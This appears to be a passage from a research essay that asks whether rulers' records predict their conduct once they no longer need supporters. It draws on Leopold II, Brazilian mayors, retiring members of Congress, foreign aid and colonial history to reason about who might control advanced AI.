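Years of living under threats may damage good motives. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. In an experiment they also cite, people behaved much less generously when their most selfish options had been removed. Neither study involved rulers, but if a career under supervision had weakened caring rulers' motives in this way, so that they behaved well only 70% of the time once they no longer depended on others,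 the forecast chance of good conduct after ten good periods would be 35%. A more hopeful reading of the same experiment is that people behave better once others stop controlling them.

Another problem with an institution's record is that the people who made it may have left. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, voters know no more about a new politician than about anyone else in the pool. If a country has had ten good periods but its present ruler took over for the last two, only those two are evidence about that ruler's aims. The probability that the ruler cares is then 32%, not 42%, and the forecast is 36%. If the ruler who once helped powerless people has been replaced by someone drawn at random, the estimate falls from 79% back to 30%. If there is an even chance that she found a successor with the same aims, and the successor is otherwise drawn at random, the estimate is 55%.

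An institution's long record can still be evidence about the pool its leaders come from. If ten presidents in a row had each treated powerless people well, one should expect more than 30% of future presidents to be caring, provided the country keeps choosing them the same way.

Past conduct may also become a poor guide when the officials below a ruler are replaced. An immigration department may have a good record because thousands of officials read applications fairly, whatever the minister wanted. If the minister replaced those officials with AI that did as he intended, applications would be read fairly only if he wanted them to be.

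## Rulers and officials whose dependence changed

The best evidence about rulers' aims should come from records of what they did after their need for supporters changed. Examples include officials who reach their last term, governments that receive money their citizens did not earn, and a nineteenth-century king who governed two countries at once under very different rules.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

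Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 until he died in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa many times larger than Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment. Comparisons between countries usually involve different rulers as well as different rules, but here the same man, with the same upbringing and character, governed both places at the same time.

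In Belgium, Leopold backed large-scale road and railway building in 1886 to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that barred children under twelve from employment and limited older children to a twelve-hour day, which was progressive for its time. Meanwhile, his agents in the Congo were forcing people to supply ivory and, later, rubber. Leopold set rubber quotas, and the Force Publique enforced them. Its men earned low salaries and large commissions, and they beat, maimed or killed people who fell short. They cut off hands to prove how many rebels they had killed. Because their rewards depended on the count, they also cut off the hands of people who had not rebelled, including children.

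Bueno de Mesquita writes that the killings may have reached ten million, citing Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* among other books. But Hochschild's figure is an estimate of the total fall in population, from disease, hunger and fewer births as well as murder. Nobody had taken a census, and historians still disagree about the total, though they agree that the forced labour and killing took place.

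Selectorate theory explains the contrast by the size of the coalition Leopold needed in each place. He needed broad support in Belgium, so he favoured policies that helped most Belgians. In the Congo he needed only the armed men who worked for him, so he paid them and kept the rest of the revenue.

The Belgian half of this explanation is weaker than it looks. Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and none of them could vote him out because he had inherited the throne. He did need ministers and a parliament to get anything done, but that means parliaments and cabinets were responsible for much of the good record that Bueno de Mesquita credits to him. They acted partly in response to the strikes and riots of 1886. One of the reforms Bueno de Mesquita lists, compulsory primary schooling, became law only in 1914, five years after Leopold died. Bueno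 de Mesquita also claims that Leopold strengthened Belgium's economic growth, measured by fuel consumption, but in the equation he reports, fuel use grew about half as fast during Leopold's reign as in other years.

The Congolese half is much harder to dispute, but it leaves open what Leopold's aims were. Bueno de Mesquita decides that the murderous Leopold comes closest to the real one, and calls him a bad person who governed well when he had to. But Leopold may have cared about Belgians and not about Africans. Barbara Emerson, a biographer generally hostile to him, wrote that he favoured relieving misery "in a spirit of benevolent paternalism" throughout his life. Both readings fit the same facts, but they differ on what he would have done to the Belgians if he had stopped needing them. They would have been in danger too if he was bad throughout, but might have been fairly safe if he was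 a paternalist at home.

Distance and racism could also explain much of the contrast. Leopold never set foot in the Congo. To separate racism from institutions, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power there in 1965, ended competitive elections and ruled for 32 years with a similarly small coalition. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, yet he stole enormous sums and used more torture than most African governments. Evidently, a ruler of the Congo did not have to be racist to treat people terribly. But Bueno de Mesquita holds Leopold responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands, so racism, distance or the demand for rubber could still have made Leopold's rule worse.

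The case also shows that being needed does not always protect people. Leopold's men terrorised Congolese workers because he needed them to collect rubber and nobody else could do it. Being needed gives workers power only if they can refuse to work, and the Force Publique made refusal deadly. A controller whose machines did all the work would have no reason to enslave anyone for rubber, but he might still want the land.

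**After 1908**

The campaigner Edmund Morel noticed that great wealth was leaving the Congo while almost nothing but weapons went in. As evidence of the atrocities spread, foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state in 1908. Bueno de Mesquita describes Belgian rule as poor by modern standards but a significant improvement on Leopold's. The new government dismantled the rubber system, but it also required people to pay taxes in money, which pushed them to work for European companies. From 1917 it forced villagers to grow cotton.

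The main political change in the Congo after 1908 was that its ruler answered to a parliament, at a time when foreign governments and newspapers were watching. Congolese people had no more votes than before, Belgium was just as far away, and racism persisted. Restraint therefore seems to have improved conduct, but it came from people who were not themselves at risk. Selectorate theory doesn't explain well why Belgian voters would use their hold over a government to help people in Africa. Falling rubber prices may also have helped, because cheaper supply from plantations in Asia soon made it much less profitable to force villagers to gather wild rubber.

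Leopold's plans for colonies, whose people would have no hold over him, predicted his rule of the Congo much better than the laws he had supported for Belgians. Hochschild describes how Leopold, before he became king, studied the profits that the Dutch were making from forced labour on Java. He then tried to get colonies in several parts of the world. Anyone who judged him in 1885 by his twenty years on the Belgian throne would have expected him to rule the Congo decently, and foreign governments accepted his assurances that his aims were humanitarian.

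### Mayors and governors in their last term

Leopold is a single, very unusual case. Term limits provide many more cases, because they remove one kind of dependence, the need for votes, on a date everyone knows in advance.

Brazil first allowed its mayors to run for a second consecutive term in 2000, but not a third. In 2003, the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending in auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Using the audit reports, Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not.

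Ferraz and Finan counted fraud in awarding contracts, payments above market prices and money that disappeared. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, 12 of the 16 contracts for school lunches received only one bid. The town had announced each contract an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to respond in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

According to the 2010 version of the study, which used reports on 496 towns, about 7.4% of the audited money involved corruption under second-term mayors. Under first-term mayors the figure was 1.9 percentage points lower. The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but not which towns had re-elected their mayors, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Ferraz and Finan therefore made several narrower comparisons:

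- Among 328 towns where the mayor ran again in 2000, they allowed for how narrowly the mayor had won or lost. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, though with wide margins of error.
- They compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, in case second-term mayors were simply more skilful politicians. The gap was 4.0 points.
- They compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had been mayor before, in case corruption takes practice. The gap was 3.8 points.

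First-term mayors were less corrupt only in ways that voters could notice. Ferraz and Finan also counted violations that voters would probably miss or not care about, such as spending a health grant on teachers' salaries or inviting too few firms to bid. Mayors in both terms committed these about equally often. So these violations hardly depended on whether a mayor needed votes, and in that respect a first term was a fair guide to a second.

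In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, even visible corruption differed little between the terms. In towns without local media, the gap was about 9 percentage points. Losing the need for votes seems to have mattered much less where somebody else could still expose or punish a mayor.

A later study makes this pattern look more plausible but the 27% figure less certain. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used the AI model GPT-4 to read 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. They confirmed that first-term mayors were less corrupt in the audits of 2003 and 2004, but found almost no difference from 2005 to 2012. The difference returned from 2013 to 2015. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, but there was no significant difference on two other measures, including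 the share of money involved.

Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions may explain why the gap disappeared and then returned. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk dropped sharply for those elected in 2012. Fear of prison would restrain mayors in both their first and second terms. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers found it by looking for something that had changed at the right times, and they had only four terms of office to compare. They also found some signs that first-term mayors from the fast-growing Workers' Party were more corrupt than other newcomers. The measure is also rough. GPT-4's estimates of the share of money involved correlated at 0.47 with Ferraz and Finan's, and even researchers who coded the reports by hand agreed only moderately with one another.

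The evidence from American governors is more mixed. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors in their last term. A 1993 draft also reports effects on minimum wages and injured workers' compensation. Raising taxes and spending is different from stealing. A Democrat who no longer had to please voters might have raised taxes to pay for schools she had always wanted to build. Once free of that restraint, these governors showed what they preferred, and whether that was worse depends on one's view of the policy.

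When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) suggests that changes in term limits explain this. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce.) In the 1950s, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so more governors in their last term had already won re-election, and voters had had a chance to remove the incompetent ones.

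An invented example based on their model shows how much this can matter. Suppose half the candidates are competent. A competent governor always succeeds when working hard and succeeds 70% of the time when coasting. An incompetent governor never succeeds. Voters re-elect only governors who have succeeded, and governors work hard only if they can run again.

| Governor | Competent | Works hard | Chance of success |
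|---|---|---|---|
| Only term allowed | 50% | No | 35% |
| First of two terms | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Second of two terms | 100% | No | 70% |

The second-term governor does best even though she has stopped trying, so someone who compared only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that needing votes makes governors worse. Alt and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing governors in the same term who could and could not run again, and then governors in different terms with the same eligibility to run again. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. Re-elected governors differed from newcomers in the same ways and by about the same amount.

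This supports relying on some parts of a ruler's record. A governor doesn't become incompetent because she no longer needs votes, so earlier evidence of her competence still applies. With advanced AI, however, a ruler's own competence may matter less, because the AI could supply much of it. People would then mainly want to know the ruler's aims, and a record of healthy state finances is weak evidence of those.

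Term limits can also make politicians' aims easier to see, because those with less to gain from staying in office hide their preferences less. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can leave voters better off for this reason.

### Members of Congress who are leaving

The voting records of retiring members of the US Congress are the strongest evidence here that officials can keep behaving the same way after they no longer need support. In *Time Series Evidence on Shirking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Lott and Bronars (1993) tracked individual members' votes from 1975 to 1990. Members voted in much the same way from year to year, and they found no economically significant change in a member's last term. The largest changes were among members who failed to win re-election.

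Those defeats suggest a reason for the stability. If voters remove members who move away from the positions they were elected on, those who last long enough to choose when to retire will mostly be people who already agreed with their voters. They were not pretending to agree, so they had no reason to act differently once they decided to leave.

A retiring member also stops depending on donors for campaign money. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes*, reasoned that retiring members should vote differently if donations had been buying their votes, but should vote as before if donors had been supporting people who agreed with them. The results favoured the second explanation.

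Other researchers have found somewhat more change in voting. Alt and colleagues list three studies, published between 1995 and 2003, in which members voted closer to their own views in their final term. They also cite a 1988 study in which members who had lost re-election voted differently from re-elected colleagues in lame-duck sessions, which are held after an election but before the new Congress meets. A Mercatus Center review reports that House members in such sessions were more likely to vote against the ideological wishes of their party leaders.

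Members' effort changed more clearly than their opinions did. The Mercatus Center analysed more than 50,000 roll-call votes and found that representatives were 50% more likely, and senators 30% more likely, to miss a vote in a lame-duck session. A representative who usually missed 4% of votes would miss 6%. These figures include members who were staying in Congress, but Lott and Bronars also found that retiring members voted less often.

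Attendance slipped while positions held because a retiring member gains free time by skipping a vote but almost nothing by voting against her usual position, since her vote is one of 435 and rarely decides anything. A Brazilian mayor in his last term could enrich himself substantially. The stable votes in Congress therefore show that people keep acting on views they share with their supporters when they have little to gain by stopping. They are weaker evidence about someone who could gain great wealth or control of a country by changing course.

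Retiring members of Congress also still depend on other people. *Horizon problems in Congress*, a dissertation that examined votes, absences, foreign travel and overdrafts at the House's own bank, argues that constituents resent opportunism and prospective employers punish it. A member who hopes to join a law firm after leaving office therefore has a reason to behave well until then. If these pressures kept members' votes stable, that stability shows that one kind of dependence can replace another, and it reveals less about members' convictions.

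### Money that citizens did not earn

If selectorate theory is right that oil revenue encourages repression where coalitions are small, oil should be bad for democracy.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, it pays for soldiers and police, and it lets a country grow rich without the education and changes in work that usually give people more political power.

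In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result. Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, and a weak dictatorship might depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data from long before most countries had found oil. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

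In a 2014 reply, Ross and Jørgen Andersen found that oil hindered democracy only after governments in developing countries nationalised it in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies owned most of the oil in those countries and kept much of the profit. If Ross and Andersen are right, a country's wealth frees its ruler from depending on citizens only if the ruler controls the money. The same would be true of revenue from an automated economy, which might go to private owners instead of the government. But the oil price also rose steeply in the 1970s, and much else in world politics changed, so the timing only suggests that nationalisation was the cause.

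Brazilian towns offer a cleaner test on a smaller scale. The federal government sets each town's share of a large fund by population bracket. A town with 10,189 people gets about a third more from this fund than one in the same state with 10,188, though the two are otherwise alike. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), compared towns on either side of such thresholds, measuring corruption with the same federal audits that Ferraz and Finan used. Towns that received more money had more corruption. Their mayors also faced less educated challengers and won re-election more often.

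The mayors in this study still needed votes, but more money made it easier to steal some and still provide enough services to satisfy voters. The windfall also weakened the field of challengers, so it affected who ran for office as well as how incumbents behaved. Brollo and colleagues explain this by supposing that opportunities to steal attract people with fewer good alternatives. Control of advanced AI would be a far larger prize, so the people competing for it might be worse than those who compete for office now.

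### Leaders who become secure

Leaders can also come to need less from their supporters without a change in rules or revenue. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, a leader can give her supporters less and still keep them once she has replaced the ones she dislikes. Fidel Castro appointed 21 cabinet ministers in 1959. Two were gone by the end of the year, and four more lost their posts in 1960.

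An autocrat's early years are therefore an especially poor guide to later conduct. In his article on Leopold, Bueno de Mesquita notes that new autocrats have a reason to imitate democrats through their risky first couple of years. He says we can't know whether Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first elected prime minister, was a sincere democrat, because his opponents murdered him within seven months of his election.

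Leaders seem to change in the predicted direction, but not by much. Melnick and colleagues' overall measure of benefits, which adds up public goods, private goods and freedom of assembly, falls by about 13% of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth year. By comparison, it differs by about one standard deviation between a fairly small coalition and a fairly large one. Spending on health, education and defence showed no significant change. The results for public goods and press freedom were no longer significant when Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader at other times. That comparison has little statistical power, though, because the average leader lasts only about four years.

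Their equations use the logarithm of time in office, so nearly half of the estimated ten-year fall in freedom of assembly comes by the third year. They chose that shape in advance, so it isn't evidence that leaders change fastest at the start. But if leaders do, anyone judging them by their first few years should look at the trend as well as the average. A leader who started with a free press and restricted it a little each year can have the same average as one who started with moderate restrictions and left them alone, but the first will probably be more restrictive in later years.

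### When conduct changed and when it held

The studies differ in whether they followed the same people, which matters a good deal for judging records.

| Case | Whose hold was weaker | Same people followed? | What was worse or different | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold in the Congo | Ministers and parliament | Yes | Forced labour and mass killing | His paternalism in Belgium |
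| Brazilian mayors in their last term | Voters | No | Visible corruption, in some periods | Violations voters rarely noticed |
| US governors in their last term | Voters | No | Taxes, spending and growth | Competence, in the model |
| Retiring members of Congress | Voters and donors | Yes | Attendance | Most votes on policy |
| Brazilian towns with larger transfers | Voters, in part | No | Corruption and the quality of candidates | The need to win elections |
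| Long-serving leaders | Their own supporters | In some tests | Freedom of assembly and torture | Spending on health, education and defence |

The studies of mayors show that average conduct got worse in some periods, but not whether the mayors who were cleanest in their first terms were still the cleanest in their second. As with the landlords in the first section, past records could still identify the best candidate even if conduct got worse overall. Only the research on Congress addresses this directly. Members' earlier votes predicted their later ones very well, so the ranking of members by their politics held even after they stopped depending on voters and donors.

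Conduct changed most where a ruler had a lot to gain and nobody else could stop him. Leopold could become enormously rich, and for years hardly anyone outside the Congo knew how. A mayor in a town with no newspaper or radio station could give a contract to his brother. Conduct stayed the same where the official had little to gain by changing, as with a single vote in Congress, or where a prosecutor restrained him in place of voters.

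The useful evidence of who would change once a restraint was gone was earlier conduct that the restraint did not explain. A mayor's clean first-term accounts would not have been enough, since honest and ambitious mayors both had reason to produce them. The minor violations that voters ignored would have been more useful, and so would the conduct of a mayor who had little chance of re-election. For Leopold, the useful evidence was his interest in forced labour abroad. For members of Congress, it was whether they had taken the same positions over many years, including when those positions lost them donations or votes.

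All of these people still depended on someone. A mayor in his last term needs a town council and can go to prison, and Leopold needed the Force Publique and buyers for his rubber. The results may therefore understate what would happen if every restraint disappeared. Suppose voters, prosecutors and journalists would each independently catch 60% of thefts. With all three watching, a thief has a 94% chance of getting caught. Removing the voters lowers it to 84%, which might deter him almost as well. Removing the prosecutors too lowers it to 60%, and removing all three lowers it to zero. In this example, a study of term limits would measure only the effect of the drop from 94% to 84%, which could be much smaller than the effect of the full drop to zero for a ruler who needed no one.

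The congressional evidence could apply more widely, because it depends less on whether anyone is watching. If voters have spent twenty years removing representatives who disagree with them, a leader who emerges may share their views on most subjects and keep acting on them. But the voters could judge their representatives only on the choices those representatives faced, and none of them had to decide whether to hold another election when nobody could make them.

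## How democracies have treated people they do not depend on

Much of what people admire in a democracy's record is its treatment of its own voters, who can remove its leaders. But elected governments have also ruled, helped and harmed people who had no vote and little other influence over them. That conduct is better evidence of a government's aims because self-interest explains less of it. It also bears on Tomás B.'s question in the 2025 thread about what life would be like for a non-citizen if a great power had AGI. Non-citizens are already in roughly the position that citizens would be in if a controller stopped needing them.

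### Foreign aid

Rich democracies give money every year to people abroad who can't vote for them. In *A Political Economy of Aid*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) studied the aid that OECD members, mostly rich democracies, gave to individual countries between 1960 and 2001. They concluded that humanitarian motives had little to do with it.

In their model, donors give aid in exchange for policy concessions. Suppose a donor wants to use a foreign port for its navy, and each citizen of that country dislikes this as much as losing $20. A ruler with 1,000 essential supporters can compensate them with $20,000, while a ruler who needs 5 million would have to spend $100 million. Rulers with small coalitions therefore sell concessions cheaply. Leaders on both sides gain from the deal, but the recipient's citizens lose.

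The data broadly fitted the model. Poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Among the recipients, those with larger coalitions, more wealth or more important policies to offer received more aid.

Charity could also explain some of this. A charitable donor would favour poor countries, and might give more to governments with large coalitions because it expected them to waste less. The finding about wealth is harder to explain that way, since a dollar usually does more good in a poorer country. Qian (2014) likewise found in *Making Progress on Foreign Aid* that very poor countries received very little of the world's aid.

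The theory is worse at predicting which countries give aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledged that they could hardly test this, because virtually all the donors in their data had the highest coalition score. *Democracy and Aid Donorship* (Fuchs and Müller, 2018) covers 114 countries since 1945, of which 88 had given aid. These include China, which began in the 1950s, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which began in the 1960s and 1970s. Democracies were, if anything, slightly less likely than autocracies to start giving, and poor democracies were especially unlikely to. Fuchs and Müller suggest that voters see aid as costly charity and support it only once they are fairly rich. Their data don't cover how much each country gave.

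Other research finds more concern for the recipients. *Not Your Parents' Foreign Aid* (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy) reports that donors have recently responded to bad government in a recipient country by favouring the kinds of aid that non-government organisations can deliver, but did not do so during the Cold War, which covers most of the years that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied. Corwin reviews evidence that donors dealing with abusive governments cut aid that benefits elites and keep aid that reaches vulnerable people, though they withhold less from governments that are useful to them. *Identifying Mutual Interests* (Heidland, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus that donors give aid out of both humanitarian concern and self-interest.

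Recent cuts show how insecure such help is. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that aid from the main donors fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. It went from 0.34% of their combined national income to 0.26%. The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors made cuts. GDP grew by 1.7% that year, so a recession doesn't explain the fall. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) points to competition from defence budgets. In June 2026, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecast a further fall of 6.9% in total aid, and a fall of 10.9% in direct aid from donor governments to the least developed countries.

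The uneven cuts partly fit the idea of aid as a purchase. Kenny and Collinson (2026) report in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* that new American commitments to Yemen, Syria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and some other very poor countries fell by more than two thirds, while those to Egypt, Pakistan and Jordan fell by 15% or less. But commitments to fight tuberculosis and malaria rose, and Congress continued to budget for a programme of about the same size. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimated that the fall in American spending, on which the people at risk had no vote, might lead to between 500,000 and a million deaths.

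Eight donors increased their aid in the same year. Norway gave 1.03% of its national income, about four times the average. Coalition size can't explain that gap, because every full democracy gets the same coalition-size score. National values might explain it, and some individuals have acted on theirs. Britain's development minister, for example, resigned in protest when the government decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. But changes in aid varied among autocracies too. The United Arab Emirates increased its aid by 55.5% in 2025, while Kuwait cut its by a fifth.

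### Elected governments and their colonies

Elected parliaments in Europe governed millions of people overseas who had no say in choosing them. Nearly all Frenchmen could vote from 1848, yet forced labour continued in French colonies in Africa until 1946. The French assembly abolished it a few months after voters in Ivory Coast elected Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who proposed the law. Colonial officials had already agreed in 1944 to phase out forced labour within five years, so he may only have hastened the change. The Congo is a partial exception, because conditions there improved under the Belgian parliament although no Congolese could vote for it.

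Britain, a long-established parliamentary democracy, ruled Bengal during the famine of 1943. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, a cyclone had damaged the harvest, and wartime spending had driven up prices. Most estimates put the deaths between 1.5 million and 3 million, in a province of about 60 million people. Rationing kept people in Britain fed throughout the war, but the war cabinet in London refused or reduced several requests for grain from its officials in India, saying it needed the ships for the war. Historians still disagree about how many ships it could have spared.

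In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He argued that people starved mainly because the price of rice rose much faster than rural wages. Other researchers think crop disease made the harvest considerably worse than the official figures suggest.

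Sen later claimed more broadly that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a free press. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, so without elections they may have little to lose from one. Elections give them a reason to prevent famine, and they learn from newspapers where people are starving.

Bengal had newspapers, but its people could not vote out the government in London. In August 1943, *The Statesman*, a British-owned paper in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in the famine. Large-scale relief began only that autumn, after a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, brought in the army. The publicity seems to have helped even without votes, though too late for many people.

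After independence in 1947, India had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. When drought hit the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the authorities hired millions of people for public works so that they could buy food. This fits Sen's explanation, but elections were not the only change. Bengal's famine happened during the Second World War, and large shipments of American grain helped India through the drought of 1966.

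The claim also depends on what counts as a functioning democracy. Bengal had an elected provincial government in 1943, although only a minority of adults could vote and a British governor could overrule it. Critics also cite Malawi, where hundreds or perhaps thousands of people starved in 2002 under an elected government. Sen stresses that Indian democracy has done much less to reduce everyday malnutrition, which rarely makes headlines, than to prevent famine.

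Sen contrasts independent India with China, where perhaps 30 million of 650 million people, about 4.6%, died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. If 3 million people died in Bengal, it lost 5% of its population. The death tolls are uncertain, and two famines can't establish a rule, but these figures don't suggest that people ruled by another country's democracy were safer than the subjects of a dictatorship. If AI left voters unable to remove their government, their position would be closer to that of Bengalis in 1943 than to that of Indian voters thirty years later.

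### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

British governments also made one of history's largest sacrifices for people who had no power over them. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from continuing it. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in this effort, mainly from disease, and that it cost 1.8% of national income a year. That percentage is about seven times what the main donor countries gave in aid in 2025.

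Most of the cost was lost business. Britain spent 0.05% of national income on the navy, courts and diplomacy, and 0.09% on compensating slave owners. The rest came from higher sugar prices and from trade and customs revenue that Britain gave up, including 0.55% from leaving the slave trade itself. These items add up to 1.95%, so the total is approximate. Britain's direct spending on the campaign was therefore lower than what donors now spend on aid. But giving up profits from harming people may be the more relevant sacrifice here, because a controller could often gain by harming people who can't resist.

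Self-interest doesn't explain the campaign well. The naval bases in West Africa had few other uses at the time, and the patrols caused serious disputes with France and the United States. Many supporters also knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlery makers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Gwee and Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

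Concern for Africans was only part of that ideology. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement. Many feared that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed them too. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that a society is almost never willing to make such a sacrifice purely to benefit foreigners.

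The Dissenters also had votes. After the Reform Act of 1832 they made up about 21% of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties was 4% to 16% of the vote, so both had reason to keep the Dissenters happy. Enslaved Africans had no power over British governments, but people who cared about slavery did. When a rival mass movement demanded cheaper sugar in 1846, Parliament equalised the duties that had favoured sugar from British colonies. Demand for slaves then rose in Brazil and Cuba.

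The campaign is therefore good evidence that voters can act on principle, but weaker evidence about what their rulers would do if they didn't need voters' support. Suppose 21% of a country's people care strongly about outsiders, and their votes can decide a close election. Both parties will try to win them over. If a citizen chosen at random then gains sole control of advanced AI, there is a 21% chance that this citizen is one of them. If not, their views no longer affect policy.

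Even a controller with good values might not act on them. Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but no significant group campaigned against it until the 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, discusses people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and still did nothing. Turning disapproval into policy took decades of petitions and meetings, which a controller could ignore.

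### Giving other people the vote

Voters and politicians have sometimes shared their power with people who had none. Some of those people could pressure them into sharing it. Before the Reform Act of 1832, Britain had riots in the countryside and political societies so large that many people feared a revolution. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy to prevent unrest.

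The theory fits votes for women less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after nearly 32,000 of them signed a petition, though they were in no position to overthrow the government. In Switzerland, only men could vote in the national referendums on women's suffrage. About two thirds of them voted no in 1959. They could have refused again in 1971, but about two thirds voted yes.

Conviction is one explanation, but there are others:

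- **Party advantage.** The political scientist Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians supported votes for women when they faced close competition and expected to gain from the new voters. Party manoeuvres could matter in other ways too. New Zealand's upper house passed the bill by 20 votes to 18 after two of its opponents switched sides to embarrass the premier.
- **Better government for existing voters.** The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many people who could already vote in nineteenth-century Britain gained from a larger electorate, because politicians who needed more votes had to offer public goods instead of favours. This is close to selectorate theory's prediction that members of a fairly large coalition will want it to grow.
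- **Protest and reputation.** Swiss women protested in 1969 against a government plan to sign the European human rights convention with an exception for women's votes. Men may have changed their minds partly because the exception was embarrassing, or because their own wives and daughters objected.

A controller who needed no one would have no rival party to outbid and no need to make politicians serve it better. It might still share power out of conviction, for the sake of family, or to be admired. But it would have far more to lose than existing voters did. When Switzerland doubled its electorate, each man lost half his share of power, though that share had been about one in a million or less. A controller who restored real elections could lose all its power.

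### People whose work nobody needs

Pensioners may be the closest existing parallel to citizens of an automated economy. Most of them no longer work, but they can vote. OECD countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions, about 30 times the share that the main donors give in foreign aid.

The difference would matter a great deal if AI replaced most workers. If automation raised a country's income from $50,000 to $500,000 per person, its people would get $40,000 each from an 8% share of that income, but only $1,300 each from a 0.26% share.

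The vote doesn't explain the whole gap. Many pensioners paid into the system for decades, younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and people generally feel more responsible for fellow citizens than for foreigners. A controller from the same country might share that feeling.

Disabled people who can't work are a better test, because some of them can't vote either. Many countries take the vote away from people under legal guardianship but still pay for their care. Relatives who vote may explain part of this support, but much of it probably reflects a belief that such people deserve help.

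Democracies have not always protected people they do not depend on. During the twentieth century, more than 30 American states passed laws that allowed compulsory sterilisation, mostly of people whom officials considered mentally unfit. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. The states had elections, newspapers and independent courts throughout, but the victims had little influence over any of them.

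### Whether a democracy would be a safer controller

Someone who would rather see a democracy than an autocracy control advanced AI may be relying on several different protections, some of which would last better than others.

| Protection | Example | If the controller needed no one |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own values and habits | A minister resigning over aid cuts | Could last, but might fade or end with a successor |
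| Supporters' values | Dissenters opposing the slave trade | Would matter only if the controller shared them or chose to listen |
| Courts | Canada's Supreme Court giving all prisoners the vote in 2002 | Would last only if someone could enforce their rulings |
| Elections and turnover | Indian governments preventing famine | Would last only if a losing ruler had to leave |
| Citizens' work and taxes | Strikes that win concessions | Would disappear |

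A democracy has an advantage because it already has courts and elections that can restrain a ruler. An autocracy would have to create them, and its ruler would usually have reasons not to.

Turnover also gives a democracy time to correct mistakes. In the thread that Tomás B. started, one commenter argued that if AI greatly changed ordinary people's economic position, American voters could change the country's direction before its long-term future was settled, whereas China might not get that chance. But turnover makes it harder to predict who would end up in control. If power became permanent during one president's term, the winner of the last election would keep it, whatever earlier presidents had been like.

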